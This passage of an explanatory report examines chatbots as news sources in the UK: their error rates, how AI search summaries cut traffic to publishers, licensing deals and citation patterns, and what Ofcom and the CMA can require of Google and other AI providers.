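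The 36% is the more useful number because the other 54 points cover answers that had no factual error but that the experts considered biased or badly sourced, and people disagree about bias far more than about who won a vote. Statement's *The Chatbots Reply to Their Critics* raises the question of the experts' own biases. Comparing the 36% with the EBU and BBC's 20% can't show that answers have become worse, because the 36% counts any factual error about elections, while the 20% counts only significant problems, across a wider range of subjects.

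The test with the most recent models is *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) by ISD, a research group that studies extremism and disinformation. It collected 400 answers from each of six chatbots in their default consumer versions, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Using consumer versions deals with Google's complaint about developer channels, but most of the questions are about when, where and how to vote in ten US states. Those questions have settled official answers, unlike questions about breaking news.

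### Better or worse than searching?

People who don't ask ChatGPT about the news often search Google instead, so it is useful to compare chatbots with search engines. In 2026, the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard did this by asking six chatbots and four search engines 30 questions based on false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran.

*AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) reports that the chatbots mostly debunked the false stories and were less likely than the search engines to pass them on unchallenged. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a thousand-year-old monastery in Kyiv, which Russia had in fact shelled. Every chatbot caught the mistake, according to *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). A search engine is at a disadvantage with a question like that because it looks for pages that match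 the words, and the best matches may be the propaganda.

Thirty questions about foreign propaganda are a narrow test, because a chatbot that is good at rejecting a famous falsehood may still get a date or a quotation wrong. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) instead measured what people learned, and found that those who used chatbots gained as much political knowledge as those who searched for themselves. This suggests that chatbots' errors were not doing serious damage to what people know about politics.

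Neither result is much comfort to people who rely on AI search summaries, which did worse than the chatbots in NPR's test.

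## What happens to publishers when AI answers the reader?

News websites make much of their money from visits, because most pages carry advertisements and advertisers generally pay according to how many people see or click on them. Xu and colleagues describe advertising as the dominant source of income for digital publishers. Subscriptions support some newspapers, but Tobitt (2026) reports in *Publishing trends for 2026* that only 10% of people in the UK pay for online news.

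Subscriptions depend on visits too, because few people pay for a newspaper they have never read. A visit also lets the publisher collect an email address and learn what its readers like.

Suppose someone wants to know what the Bank of England decided today. On an ordinary search results page, she might click on a Guardian report and see two or three adverts. If ChatGPT or Google gives her the new interest rate and the reasons for it, she may not need to open the article, even if the answer draws on it. If she doesn't open it, the Guardian earns nothing from her question, though it has still paid the reporter.

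A site's advertising income from search is roughly:

searches × visits per search × pages per visit × income per page.

AI answers could reduce the number of visits publishers get per search. Google argues that these answers also lead people to search more and that the remaining visits are worth more, which could make up for the loss.

### How many people click through?

The Reuters Institute asked people in 27 markets how often they click through to the original news source. Only 4% said they always or often do so from an AI chatbot, compared with 19% from search engines and 17% from social media. In the UK, the figures were 1% for chatbots and 9% for social media.

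The 4% is a share of everyone surveyed, including the 91% who don't use a chatbot for news and so had no links to follow. Among the 9% who do use one, a little under half click regularly (4 ÷ 9 = 44%). Tobitt reports the share of users as 42%, ranging from 26% in Denmark to 56% in South Korea.

The same calculation for the UK suggests that only a quarter of chatbot news users click regularly (1 ÷ 4), but rounding makes that result almost useless. The 1% could be between 0.5% and 1.5%, and the 4% between 3.5% and 4.5%, so the true share could be as low as 11% (0.5 ÷ 4.5) or as high as 43% (1.5 ÷ 3.5), which would match the international figure. The 1% also represents only about 20 people in a sample of about 2,000.

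Few people therefore click through regularly from chatbots, mainly because few people use them for news. Chatbot users may even click more readily than people who get news from social media. Social media and video networks reach 54% of people for news, and 17% of people click through regularly from social media. That is roughly three in ten of its users, although the two figures cover different sets of markets.

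People may also overstate how often they click. In an Ipsos survey of 1,000 people in the UK for the Association of Online Publishers (AOP), a trade body, only 26% of ChatGPT users said they would click on at least one media link in an answer. The figure was 34% for a Google search with an AI Overview and 37% for AI Mode (Reeves, 2026, *Unreliable AI answers are ‘good enough’ for most users of platforms*).

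The AOP survey also found that about a third of users felt no need to click if they completely distrusted the source, and the same proportion felt no need if they completely trusted it. This is awkward for well-known newspapers, because a link to the Financial Times, for example, can reassure readers enough that they don't click it.

### Does the AI answer itself stop people clicking?

Browsing records show fewer clicks than surveys suggest. The Pew Research Center found that 8% of Google users who saw an AI summary clicked on an ordinary link, half the rate of those who didn't see one (Fortune, 2025). But Google shows summaries mostly for questions, and people who ask simple questions may be less likely to click anyway.

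Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, ran an experiment to address this problem. They recruited 1,065 people in the USA, who installed a Chrome extension and used Google as usual for two weeks in January and February 2026. The extension left Google unchanged for 396 of them, chosen at random. For another 374, it removed every AI Overview and moved the other results up to fill the gap. More than 95% of people in both groups noticed no change or weren't sure.

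AI Overviews appeared, or would have appeared, for 42% of searches. The results for those searches were:

| | Overview shown | Overview hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks to outside websites per search | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Searches with no click to an outside website | 72% | 54% |
| Clicks on adverts per search | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The overviews cut clicks to outside websites by 38%. The two groups clicked at almost the same rate on searches that didn't trigger an overview, which is good evidence that the overviews caused the difference. Nearly all of the effect came from overviews at the top of the page. Those lower down made no measurable difference, although Google may place them there for different kinds of questions.

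The effect on total traffic is smaller than 38%, because overviews appear on 42% of searches. The experiment implies a loss of about 15% of all clicks from Google to outside websites.

News sites would probably have lost an even smaller share of their clicks when Agarwal and Sen ran their experiment. Xu and colleagues found overviews on 7.5% of political searches. If those overviews had the same effect as the ones in the experiment, political sites would have lost about 3% of their clicks from Google. If overviews appeared on 16% of searches, close to the rate Shehata found for UK breaking news in July, the loss would be about 6%, or less if the newer rows of articles encourage people to click.

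The participants were paid volunteers using desktop computers, and their searches ranged from shopping to health. The experiment gives a reliable estimate of how overviews change the behaviour of people like them, but applying it to people in Britain who read news on their phones involves some guesswork.

### How much traffic have publishers lost?

British news publishers depend heavily on Google. In its *Consultation* (2026), the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's competition regulator, used data from 13 responses to find that Google Search and Google's Discover feed supplied 37% of news publishers' online referrals, more than all other third-party sources combined. Much of the rest must therefore come from people who go straight to a publisher's site.

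The most detailed UK measurements come from an analysis commissioned by the AOP, which covered eight large publishing groups and 10.8 billion page views in the first half of 2025. *Google search traffic to leading UK publishers set to halve* (Reeves, 2026) reports that visits from ordinary Google search results fell by 7.1% between the first and second quarters. News publishers lost about 5% of these visits, and publishers of consumer and business titles lost 18%.

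Google traffic to guides and how-to articles fell by more than 20%, while traffic to opinion pieces rose by 4%. This pattern would make sense if AI were the cause, since an AI Overview can answer a how-to question but is a poor substitute for a columnist's opinion. Traffic to ordinary news reports, which accounted for most of the visits, fell by 4%.

The headline forecast that Google traffic will halve by the third quarter of 2027 is much weaker. It assumes that the 7.1% fall will repeat every quarter, which would leave 48% of the original traffic after ten quarters (0.929¹⁰ ≈ 0.48). At the news publishers' rate of 5%, halving would take about a year longer. Both estimates are based on a single change between winter and spring. Some of that change could be seasonal or due to what was in the news, and traffic to sports articles rose by 37% over the same three months.

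In longer-running data from Chartbeat, a company that measures traffic for publishers, Google search visits to more than 2,500 news sites worldwide also fell by 33% between November 2024 and November 2025. AI Overviews may account for only part of this, according to the Reuters Institute's *Journalism, media, and technology trends and predictions 2026* (2026), because Google largely kept them away from hard news. The University of Oxford's *News publishers expect search traffic to fall by more than 40%* reports that visits from Google Discover fell by 21%.

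Small publishers have lost the largest share of their search traffic. Over two years, it fell by 60% for sites with 1,000 to 10,000 page views a day, compared with 22% for those with more than 100,000, according to Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (2026), which also uses Chartbeat's figures. Some readers open a well-known newspaper's app or type in its address, but few may think to look for a small site by name.

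Total readership has held up better than search traffic. Publishers tracked by Chartbeat had 6% fewer weekly page views in 2025 than in 2024, a drop Axios considers within the normal range for a year with fewer elections. Direct visits, newsletters and apps made up some of the loss from search.

British sites seem to have had a worse year since then. TechCentral.ie reports figures from Similarweb, another web analytics company, showing that UK news sites lost 26% of their traffic in a year and none of the 20 largest gained any. AI Overviews, which the article links to the decline, are unlikely to explain most of it. If Google supplies 37% of visits, it would have had to send 70% fewer readers to cause the whole decline. A 33% fall in readers from Google, like the one Chartbeat measured worldwide, would account for about 12 of the 26 points. Falling interest in news probably explains some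 of the rest.

Publishers disagree about how much AI answers have hurt them. Tobitt (2026), in *‘Search isn’t dead, it’s fragmenting’*, reports that Carly Steven, who runs search strategy at the Daily Mail, says the overall effect of AI Overviews has not been that severe, though she agrees that clicks drop sharply when an overview appears. Her account is consistent with the experiment, because a large drop in clicks on a small share of searches produces a modest loss overall.

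### What do news executives expect?

The Reuters Institute also surveyed 280 editors, chief executives and digital managers in 51 countries. On average, they expected search traffic to fall by 43% over the next three years. About a fifth expected to lose more than 75%, while a few expected to lose less than 20%.

The executives' forecast of a 43% fall over three years equals a fall of about 17% a year, half the rate Chartbeat had just measured. They were predicting that the decline would slow, although coverage of the survey tended to present their forecast as alarming. They were not a random sample of publishers, and their answers may partly reflect experience with other technology companies, such as Facebook, whose referrals to news sites had also fallen by 43% in the previous three years.

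Many publishers are already changing what they publish. Far more of them planned to increase original investigations than to cut them, while more planned to cut general news and service journalism (practical advice) than to increase it. If they follow through, there will be fewer of the articles that AI tools summarise most easily.

### Do AI companies send useful traffic?

Google argues that AI Overviews help people find what they want and link them to useful pages, which could increase both searches and visits. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026) notes that earlier research on news aggregators mostly supports this kind of argument. For example, other publishers lost traffic when Google News stopped carrying Associated Press articles, and Spanish publishers lost visitors when Google News became unavailable in Spain.

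Google also found in its own research that showing less detail about publishers' articles in search results cut traffic to those publishers by 45%, as the CMA notes. Google published the research in 2019 while opposing a European copyright law.

These results don't carry over easily to AI answers. A headline and a sentence show readers that an article exists and make them want to read the rest, but an AI summary that gives the new interest rate, the committee's vote and the reasons may leave them nothing to look up.

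The American experiment also found little sign of the benefits Google describes. People who saw AI Overviews didn't search more often than those who saw none. When they clicked, they spent no longer on the sites and were no less likely to leave straight away, according to a later summary by Agarwal and Sen. Links inside the overviews produced only about 8% of all clicks. People who no longer saw overviews were just as satisfied with their searches.

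Two weeks is too short to rule out a slow change in habits. If AI makes Google more useful, people might search more over several years, and publishers could recover some visits.

Chatbots are sending a fast-growing number of readers to news sites. Visits from ChatGPT to publishers tracked by Chartbeat more than tripled between December 2024 and December 2025. Similarweb's *How GenAI Is Setting the Agenda for UK Publishers* reports a 25-fold rise for British publishers, with The Guardian in the lead.

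ChatGPT still sends publishers very few visits. Google search sends about 500 times as many, according to the Reuters Institute, even after a 33% fall. For every 500 visits Google sends now, it used to send about 750, so publishers have lost about 250 visits from Google and gained at most one from ChatGPT.

ChatGPT's referrals to websites in general nearly tripled again in May 2026, after a change that Similarweb's *ChatGPT Referral Traffic Near Triples Overnight* describes. Even if news sites gained as much as other sites, Google search would send them more than 150 times as many visits as ChatGPT does. About 60% of ChatGPT's referrals now go to a site's home page, up from around 30%. That could make a newspaper better known, but a home page is less useful to someone checking a particular claim.

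Readers who arrive from chatbots also seem to leave quickly. Axios reports that AI platforms send more page views to news sites than to other kinds of site, but that engagement per article is lowest on news sites. Many of these readers may only be checking a fact. In the Digital News Report, 51% of the chatbot users who click through said they wanted more detail, compared with 59% of search users and 60% of social media users. A quick check gives the publisher little time to show adverts or sell a subscription.

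### Who gets the advertising money?

Ofcom reports that UK search advertising rose by 6% in 2025 to £17.9 billion, and concludes that AI answers are not yet affecting search revenues.

That is reassuring mainly for Google, because most of this money goes to search companies. Publishers earn theirs from adverts beside their articles. Spending on advertising with UK newspapers and their websites fell by 5% to £1,107 million in the same year. Ofcom's "other" category of online advertising, which includes much of the advertising around publishers' content, fell by 2%.

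The experiment helps explain how both trends can continue together. AI Overviews reduced clicks to ordinary websites but did not measurably change clicks on Google's adverts. Google can therefore keep the income from a search even when the publisher loses the visit.

AI is unlikely to have caused most of the 5% fall, because newspaper advertising was already shrinking. It fell by 8% in 2023 and 4% in 2024, and by 2025 it was 35% below its 2019 level, before allowing for inflation. The 2025 figures also use a new method for counting online adverts. So far there is no clear sign of a sudden loss from AI, though one would be hard to spot in a decline this long.

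Publishers that rely on many visits and automatically sold adverts have the most to lose. The BBC's UK website carries no adverts, so when it loses clicks it loses contact with the public but no advertising income. Newspapers with many subscribers are in between, because existing subscribers keep paying but fewer people discover the paper.

### Can licensing deals replace the visits?

Some publishers have agreed to let AI companies use their journalism for payment. The Guardian signed with OpenAI in February 2025, Press Gazette reported, after the Financial Times and News Corp had done so. Reuters had a deal with Meta, and the Daily Mail's owner, DMG Media, had one with a smaller company, ProRata. Amazon has since signed deals with several American publishers, including The New York Times. Google began offering publishers money in December 2025 but described the money as part of a wider partnership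 programme, not as payment for AI licences.

*AI answers cite ‘narrow range’ of top newsbrands* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that the Guardian's agreement covers short summaries and extracts in ChatGPT, with credit to the newspaper. Other deals cover training, a share of advertising revenue or a prominent position in answers. Companies rarely publish the terms, so it is hard to compare what publishers receive with what they lose in traffic.

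Most news executives don't expect much income from AI companies. In the Reuters Institute's survey, 20% thought it would be substantial, 49% expected a minor contribution and 20% expected none. Those who expected substantial income came mainly from upmarket newspapers, while many of those who expected none worked for local publishers, public broadcasters or companies in smaller countries.

A fixed payment could replace lost advertising income, but Agarwal and Sen point out that it doesn't bring new subscribers or help a publisher learn what its readers want. It could also leave publishers dependent on a company that might offer less when the contract ends. Large publishers can bargain for a licence much more easily than small ones, which have already lost the most search traffic.

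### Do licensed outlets appear more often?

The Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a British think tank, tested which news outlets AI tools cite. In October and November 2025, it gave four tools 100 news questions written by another AI model, and it examined more than 2,500 links. Google produced an AI Overview for only 61 of the questions. The results below come from IPPR's *Revealed* (2026) and from Tobitt.

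| Tool | Most cited news outlet | Answers citing it | Share of links to news outlets |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | The Guardian | 58% | 27% |
| Gemini | The Guardian | 53% | 37% |
| Google AI Overviews | BBC | 52.5% | 41% |
| Perplexity | BBC | 36% | 31% |

ChatGPT and Gemini never cited the BBC, because it tries to stop AI companies from using its articles. OpenAI says it respects that choice and that ChatGPT's answers include direct links to their sources, according to City AM's *BBC left out of ChatGPT AI news sources*. IPPR's headline was that ChatGPT drew more on GB News than on the BBC, but GB News appeared in only 3% of answers.

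Perplexity often cited the BBC, even though the BBC also blocks its crawler. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, has accused Perplexity of using disguised crawlers to get around such blocks. Perplexity says it respects publishers' instructions and has changed its agreements with outside suppliers to make sure they do the same.

At the time of the test, publishers couldn't keep their articles out of AI Overviews without harming their position in ordinary search results. This probably explains why the BBC was absent from Gemini but dominated AI Overviews. The CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026) has since addressed that trade-off.

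The evidence that a licence leads to more citations is mixed. The Guardian and the Financial Times both have deals with OpenAI, and both were among ChatGPT's four most cited news sources. The Financial Times is stronger evidence of a link, because it keeps most of its articles behind a paywall, where an unlicensed crawler would normally struggle to read them.

But The Guardian's deal with OpenAI can't explain why it also came first on Gemini. The Guardian's articles are free to read, so any AI tool that it doesn't block can use them. The Sun appeared in only 1% of ChatGPT's answers, although its owner, News Corp, has a deal with OpenAI. The Independent and Reuters were both in the top four, and Reuters has no licensing deal with OpenAI, according to Digiday's *ChatGPT referral traffic to publishers’ sites has nearly doubled this year* (2025). Reuters and The Guardian each received about 1.5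 million visits from ChatGPT in April 2025. However, OpenAI had named Reuters among the publishers it worked with on ChatGPT's search feature, so the comparison is imperfect.

With only 100 questions, the margin of error on The Guardian's 58% is about ten percentage points, and IPPR warns that the sources AI tools use can change overnight. A better test would be to ask ChatGPT the same kinds of question for several months before and after a newspaper signs a deal, then compare the change in the newspaper's figure with the change for similar newspapers without a deal.

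## What can UK regulators do about AI as a source of news?

No UK regulator can make ChatGPT correct an answer about the news just because it is wrong. Regulators have more power over Google, but that power comes from its dominance of search and has little to do with whether its AI gets the facts right.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Accuracy and impartiality rules for broadcast news | In force, but not for AI tools |
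| Online Safety Act duties on illegal content | In force for some chatbots, including those that search the web |
| Extending those duties to other chatbots | Power became law in April 2026, but ministers must make regulations to use it |
| Plurality checks on media mergers | In force for newspapers and broadcasters |
| Plurality rules for online intermediaries | Only suggested |
| Publishers' right to keep content out of Google's AI answers, and clear attribution | In force since 3 December, with page-by-page control due in March 2027 |
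| Search choice screen that could include AI assistants | Proposed |
| Making Google pay for news | Only suggested |
| Copyright exception for AI training | Proposed in 2024, but ministers have backed away |
| Prominence for trusted news in AI answers | Only suggested |

### Do the rules for broadcast news apply?

The Communications Act 2003 requires Ofcom to make sure that television and radio report news with due accuracy and present it with due impartiality. Under Ofcom's Broadcasting Code, broadcasters should normally go on air quickly to correct significant mistakes. Ofcom can fine a broadcaster that breaks the rules and, in serious cases, take away its licence.

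ChatGPT has no broadcasting licence and doesn't need one, so it breaks none of these rules if it gives last month's interest rate as today's. If a newsreader read out the same answer on the radio, the station would be responsible, even if AI had written the script.

The broadcasting rules do not cover newspapers either. Many newspapers belong to IPSO, a complaints body that the industry set up and that can require members to print corrections. AI companies have no equivalent body in the UK.

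People can also sue for defamation if a false AI answer about them seriously harms their reputation. Or they can use data protection law, which the Information Commissioner enforces and which requires organisations to keep personal data accurate. Neither option helps with errors that aren't about a person, such as a wrong interest rate.

### Which chatbots does the Online Safety Act cover?

The Online Safety Act 2023 requires online services to protect people from illegal content and children from certain other harmful material. Ofcom enforces it and can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

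The Act predates most people's use of chatbots, and even the people in charge of it have been confused about what it covers. Westminster Brief's *Online Safety* records a Commons debate in November 2025 in which an MP complained that ministers and Ofcom had given her committee conflicting evidence about whether the Act covered generative AI. The minister replied that it covers chatbots that have live search or let users interact with each other.

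Ofcom published its own explanation, *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025), the following month. According to a summary by the law firm RPC, *Ofcom publishes an explainer on the regulation of AI chatbots*, a chatbot falls outside the Act if it only talks to users one to one, doesn't search multiple websites or databases, and can't generate pornography.

ChatGPT's search function should fall within the Act because it searches the web, as should Google's AI Overviews. It is less clear whether the Act covers answers that come only from a model's training. Ofcom has said that images and videos a chatbot makes without searching the internet are generally out of scope, and the same reasoning could apply to text. Two people could then ask ChatGPT the same question and get answers with different legal protection, depending on whether it had searched the web.

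This makes no difference for most news errors, because the Act doesn't require answers to be true. It mainly covers crimes such as terrorism, fraud and child sexual abuse, and material that is especially harmful to children. ChatGPT's error in naming Francis as pope a month after his death was not illegal. The Act made it an offence to send false information, but only if the sender knows it is false and intends to cause real harm.

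Foreign propaganda is a partial exception, because foreign interference is one of the offences services must deal with. If a chatbot with search kept sending people to a hostile state's disinformation, Ofcom might have grounds to act, but it would have to show that the material met the legal definition of the offence.

### What changed in 2026?

In February, the UK government (2026) said it would seek a power to make chatbots not covered by the Act protect users from illegal content. The Crime and Policing Act became law on 29 April, and MLex's *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties* (2026) reported that chatbots were "set to be brought into scope" of the illegal content rules.

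The new law doesn't do this by itself. Stephenson Harwood's *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws* explains that ministers are expected to amend the Online Safety Act through secondary legislation, which they draft and Parliament approves or rejects. They can also use powers in the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act, which became law at about the same time.

Critics objected to this way of making law. Tech Policy Press' *UK Seeks More Powers Under Online Safety Act to Tackle AI Harms* reported that the changes could add up to a third to the existing rules, and that MPs could approve or reject the changes but not amend them. Lauro Fava, a technology lawyer quoted in Pinsent Masons' *‘Tailored rules’ for AI chatbots ‘would add to Online Safety Act complexity’*, thought chatbots would need rules of their own, which would complicate an Act he already considered too prescriptive.

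The power is aimed at illegal content, so even if ministers use it fully, a chatbot that misquotes a union leader or cites a 20-year-old article will still be within the law.

### Does an AI tool count towards media plurality?

Media plurality depends on having a number of independent news sources and on no owner or gateway having too much say over the news people see. The UK protects plurality mainly by checking mergers. If a deal involving a newspaper or broadcaster raises concerns, a minister can intervene and ask Ofcom to assess the deal.

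These checks are important in 2026. The Reuters Institute reports that Axel Springer's £575 million offer for the Daily Telegraph received fast-tracked approval, and that Sky has proposed merging with ITV's broadcasting business.

Ofcom's survey helps in cases like these by showing how far audiences overlap. ITV reaches 50% of adults and Sky about a third, so together they could reach anything from 50% to about 83%. If the total were 50%, everyone who gets news from Sky would also get it from ITV, and the merger would leave those people with one fewer separate source.

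Reach doesn't show how much people rely on each source, so Ofcom has also used a measure called share of references. It counts each source a person uses, weighted by how often they use it:

share of references = a provider's weighted references ÷ all weighted references.

Someone who gets news from the BBC 30 times a month and from ChatGPT twice adds one person to the reach of each. Share of references counts each use, so the BBC gets 30 out of 32, or 94%, and ChatGPT gets 6%. If Ofcom published this share for AI tools, it would be a much better measure of AI's importance than the 21% reach figure.

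It would still miss how an AI tool selects its sources. If both ChatGPT answers came from Guardian articles, ChatGPT would have selected the Guardian over every other newspaper, which is the kind of control over news that plurality policy is supposed to limit.

The merger checks don't deal with that control. If OpenAI bought a national newspaper, ministers could intervene because of the newspaper, but ChatGPT gaining more users doesn't trigger a plurality review. Ofcom concluded in 2022 that the UK might need new rules for online intermediaries because existing rules didn't address their influence. It was thinking mainly of social media and search engines, but the argument applies at least as well to a tool that writes the news summary itself.

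### What can the CMA make Google do?

The CMA, the competition regulator, has gone further than Ofcom. Under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, it can give a company "strategic market status" if the company has substantial, entrenched market power in a digital activity and a position of strategic significance. The status lets the CMA impose rules called conduct requirements on that activity, but it is not a finding of wrongdoing.

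The CMA designated Google as having strategic market status in general search in October 2025. The designation covers AI Overviews and AI Mode, which the CMA considered "deeply embedded within the Search infrastructure", according to Macfarlanes' *Key takeaways from the CMA's first round of SMS designations*. It does not cover the Gemini assistant, but the CMA is keeping that under review.

On 3 June 2026 the CMA imposed its first conduct requirement on Google, which concerns publishers. Most of it took effect on 3 December. According to the CMA's *The publisher conduct requirement* (2026), publishers must be able to withhold their content from two uses:

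- training Google's AI models, both for search and for other products
- grounding, which means using web pages to write or check an answer, in search features and in the Gemini assistant

Google must not punish a publisher for keeping its articles out of AI answers, for example by ranking them lower in ordinary search results. The rule covers answers shown to readers in the UK, wherever the publisher is based, so a newspaper in New York can keep its articles out of AI answers shown in Leeds. The CMA also added a safeguard against Google retaliating in other countries.

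Publishers must be able to stop their content from being used to support AI answers in search. They must be able to opt out whole sections of a site now, and single pages from March 2027. The Guardian, for example, could keep its investigations out of AI Overviews but leave its recipes in.

Google must also take reasonable steps to attribute content clearly and accurately in its AI search features, with a clear way to reach the original. This requirement doesn't cover the Gemini assistant, which had by far the worst sourcing in the EBU and BBC's test.

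### Why doesn't the requirement say more about accuracy?

The CMA's January proposal would have required Google to ensure and measure the factuality of its AI answers, and the CMA's draft guidance mentioned factuality metrics. Google argued that these metrics would reveal sensitive information to competitors and be of no use to publishers.

The CMA dropped the metrics. It accepted that AI answers can't always be completely accurate, and noted that figures from Google alone wouldn't let anyone compare it with its rivals. It also said it had seen no evidence that Google was less factual than comparable services. Google still has to explain the steps it takes to ensure and measure factuality.

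Figures from Google alone would still have shown whether its answers were getting better or worse, though the point about comparison is fair. Being no worse than its competitors is also a low standard, because all four tools in the EBU and BBC's study had significant accuracy problems in about a fifth of their answers.

The CMA also rejected a special complaints procedure for attribution errors, because Google might have to handle complaints about a significant share of the several billion websites in its index. If an AI Overview misrepresents a publisher's article, the publisher can use Google's thumbs-down button or stop Google from using the article, but it has no right to a correction.

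### Will publishers use the opt-out?

On the day the CMA announced its decision, Google began testing a control that lets some UK site owners opt out of its AI search features. Google said in *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners* that it would not use a site's choice as a ranking signal for ordinary results and that it planned to offer the control worldwide. It also warned that sites that opted out would get no traffic from these features.

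The main weakness of the opt-out, as that warning suggests, is that when one newspaper withdraws, Google can still write an AI Overview from its rivals' articles. The newspaper loses its link in the overview, but the overview still answers the reader's question and takes clicks from the ordinary results below. A publisher gets back its lost clicks only if so many others also withdraw that Google has too little to write from. Newspapers that agreed to withdraw together might themselves break competition law.

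Publishers' reactions were mixed. Meadows (2026) reported in *Society responds to CMA conduct requirement for Google* that the Society of Editors welcomed the decision. People quoted in Digiday's *Google’s AI opt-out leaves publishers with a choice they can’t safely use* were more doubtful. Paul Bannister of Raptive, an advertising company, called the opt-out "nonsensical" and expected nobody to use it. Phil Andraos, who runs Reuters Digital, said there was "not enough data" to decide.

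Some of their complaints were about Google's first version of the control. In June, Google told publishers how often their pages appeared in AI answers but not how often people clicked. The full requirement includes clicks and click-through rates, so Andraos should now have more data. But the figures combine AI Overviews with AI Mode, because Google argued that people move between the two and the CMA didn't insist on separate figures.

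Many publishers wanted Google to use separate crawlers for search and AI, so they could block one and allow the other themselves. The CMA decided that better controls were more proportionate. It found that separate crawlers would be no more effective, since someone would still have to check what Google did with the pages internally. It also rejected calls for an independent audit at the start. Google will report on its compliance every six months in the first year, and the CMA can order an expert review if it has concerns.

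The number of publishers that opt out will be hard to interpret. Stuart Forrest, a former Bauer Media executive, told Digiday that Google could present a low number as proof that publishers are happy, when they may be afraid to opt out. New payment deals would be a clearer sign of success, because the requirement is supposed to strengthen publishers' bargaining position. The CMA says it will monitor both opt-outs and payment deals.

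### Could the CMA make Google pay?

The requirement doesn't make Google pay for anything, which limits its practical effect, according to Steptoe's *The Tiger Awakes*. InPublishing reports that the News Media Association, which represents UK news publishers, wants the CMA to make Google negotiate fair terms. Impress and the Independent Media Association say some small publishers get up to 90% of their traffic from search, and that delaying work on fair terms by 12 months is "dangerous" for plurality.

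Sarah Cardell, the CMA's chief executive, told a House of Lords committee in July that the regulator was ready to do more, "including work on payment for content if needed", though she made no formal proposal.

A plan that is further along could send more people to AI tools. In September, the CMA (2026) updated its proposals to help people choose a search provider on Android phones and in Chrome. *Google faces 12-slot UK search choice screen open to AI assistants* (Rijo, 2026) describes a screen that people couldn't skip and that could include AI assistants. The consultation closed on 9 October, and the CMA was still analysing responses on 5 November, according to *CMA still weighing responses on Google search user choice rule* (Wraight, 2026).

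In February, the News Media Association (2026) had already opposed including AI assistants. It argued that they send publishers very few readers and don't face the same rules as Google. This concern is reasonable, because if a user switched from Google to ChatGPT, publishers would lose the protections they had just gained. But excluding assistants would also protect Google from some of its most serious competitors, even though the rule is meant to promote competition.

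The conduct requirements on Google do not apply to ChatGPT, the most popular AI tool for news. The CMA could impose similar rules on OpenAI only after investigating the company and finding that it had entrenched market power.

### Where does copyright policy stand?

Copyright protects the wording of an article but not the facts in it. ChatGPT can therefore report an interest rate cut without infringing the Financial Times' copyright, but it could infringe by reproducing several paragraphs of its article. No regulator enforces copyright for publishers, who have to go to court themselves.

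Training is more contentious because it involves copying whole articles. UK law allows copying for computer analysis in non-commercial research. In December 2024, the government proposed a much wider exception that would let AI companies train on published work unless the owner opted out. Publishers, musicians and authors objected strongly, and ministers backed away from it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 required the government to report on the subject but did not change copyright law.

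The courts also haven't decided whether training AI on copyrighted works in the UK needs permission. In November 2025, the High Court largely rejected Getty Images' case against Stability AI, ruling that a model that doesn't store copies of the works it was trained on isn't an infringing copy. Getty had already dropped its claim about training, so the judge didn't rule on it.

### Should trusted news get a better place in AI answers?

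The Media Act 2024 requires smart TV platforms to make services such as BBC iPlayer and ITVX easy to find. In 2025, Ofcom called for public service programmes to be prominent on YouTube as well. Requiring similar prominence for news in AI answers would need a new law.

A prominence rule for AI would also be harder to design. On a television, prominence means a good position on the home screen. In an AI answer, it could mean putting the BBC's link first or preferring the BBC's account when sources disagree. The second would be a much greater privilege. ChatGPT couldn't feature BBC articles while the BBC blocks it from using them.

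Someone would also have to decide which publishers count as trusted, and the list would probably favour large, established organisations over small local sites. The think tank IPPR has suggested a milder measure, a "nutrition label" showing where an AI answer came from, which would help readers judge the sources without a regulator ranking them.

### Is there a good case for going further?

The case for regulating Google's bargaining position is strong. Few news publishers can do without Google, so they had little power to refuse its terms. The CMA could address this imbalance without deciding whether any news story was true.

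Regulating the answers themselves is harder to justify. If Ofcom applied broadcasting standards to ChatGPT, it would often have to judge the newspaper articles behind the answers, and the UK has long kept state regulators from policing newspapers' accuracy. An impartiality rule would raise the same problem and could push AI companies to refuse political questions altogether.

Chatbots would also be harder for Ofcom to monitor in practice than broadcasters. Everyone who watches the BBC's ten o'clock news sees the same programme, and Ofcom can watch the recording if someone complains. A chatbot may give a million people slightly different answers to the same question, and its answers may change the next day. Ofcom would have to test samples of answers and set an acceptable error rate.

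Google says the CMA's reporting duties could divert money from innovation and investment in the UK. It has an interest in saying so, and it was planning an opt-out before the CMA's final decision, which suggests that offering one wasn't especially burdensome. The cost argument is stronger for smaller AI companies, which could struggle with rules that Google can easily afford.

The limited evidence is a better reason for caution. Few people in the UK use a chatbot for news in a given week, and most of the error rates come from older models. Requiring every large AI company to publish accuracy figures from the same test would be a sensible first step. It would also answer the CMA's objection to making only Google publish them. But the CMA can impose conduct requirements only on companies it has designated, and Ofcom has no duty of accuracy to enforce against AI tools, so Parliament would probably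 have to legislate.
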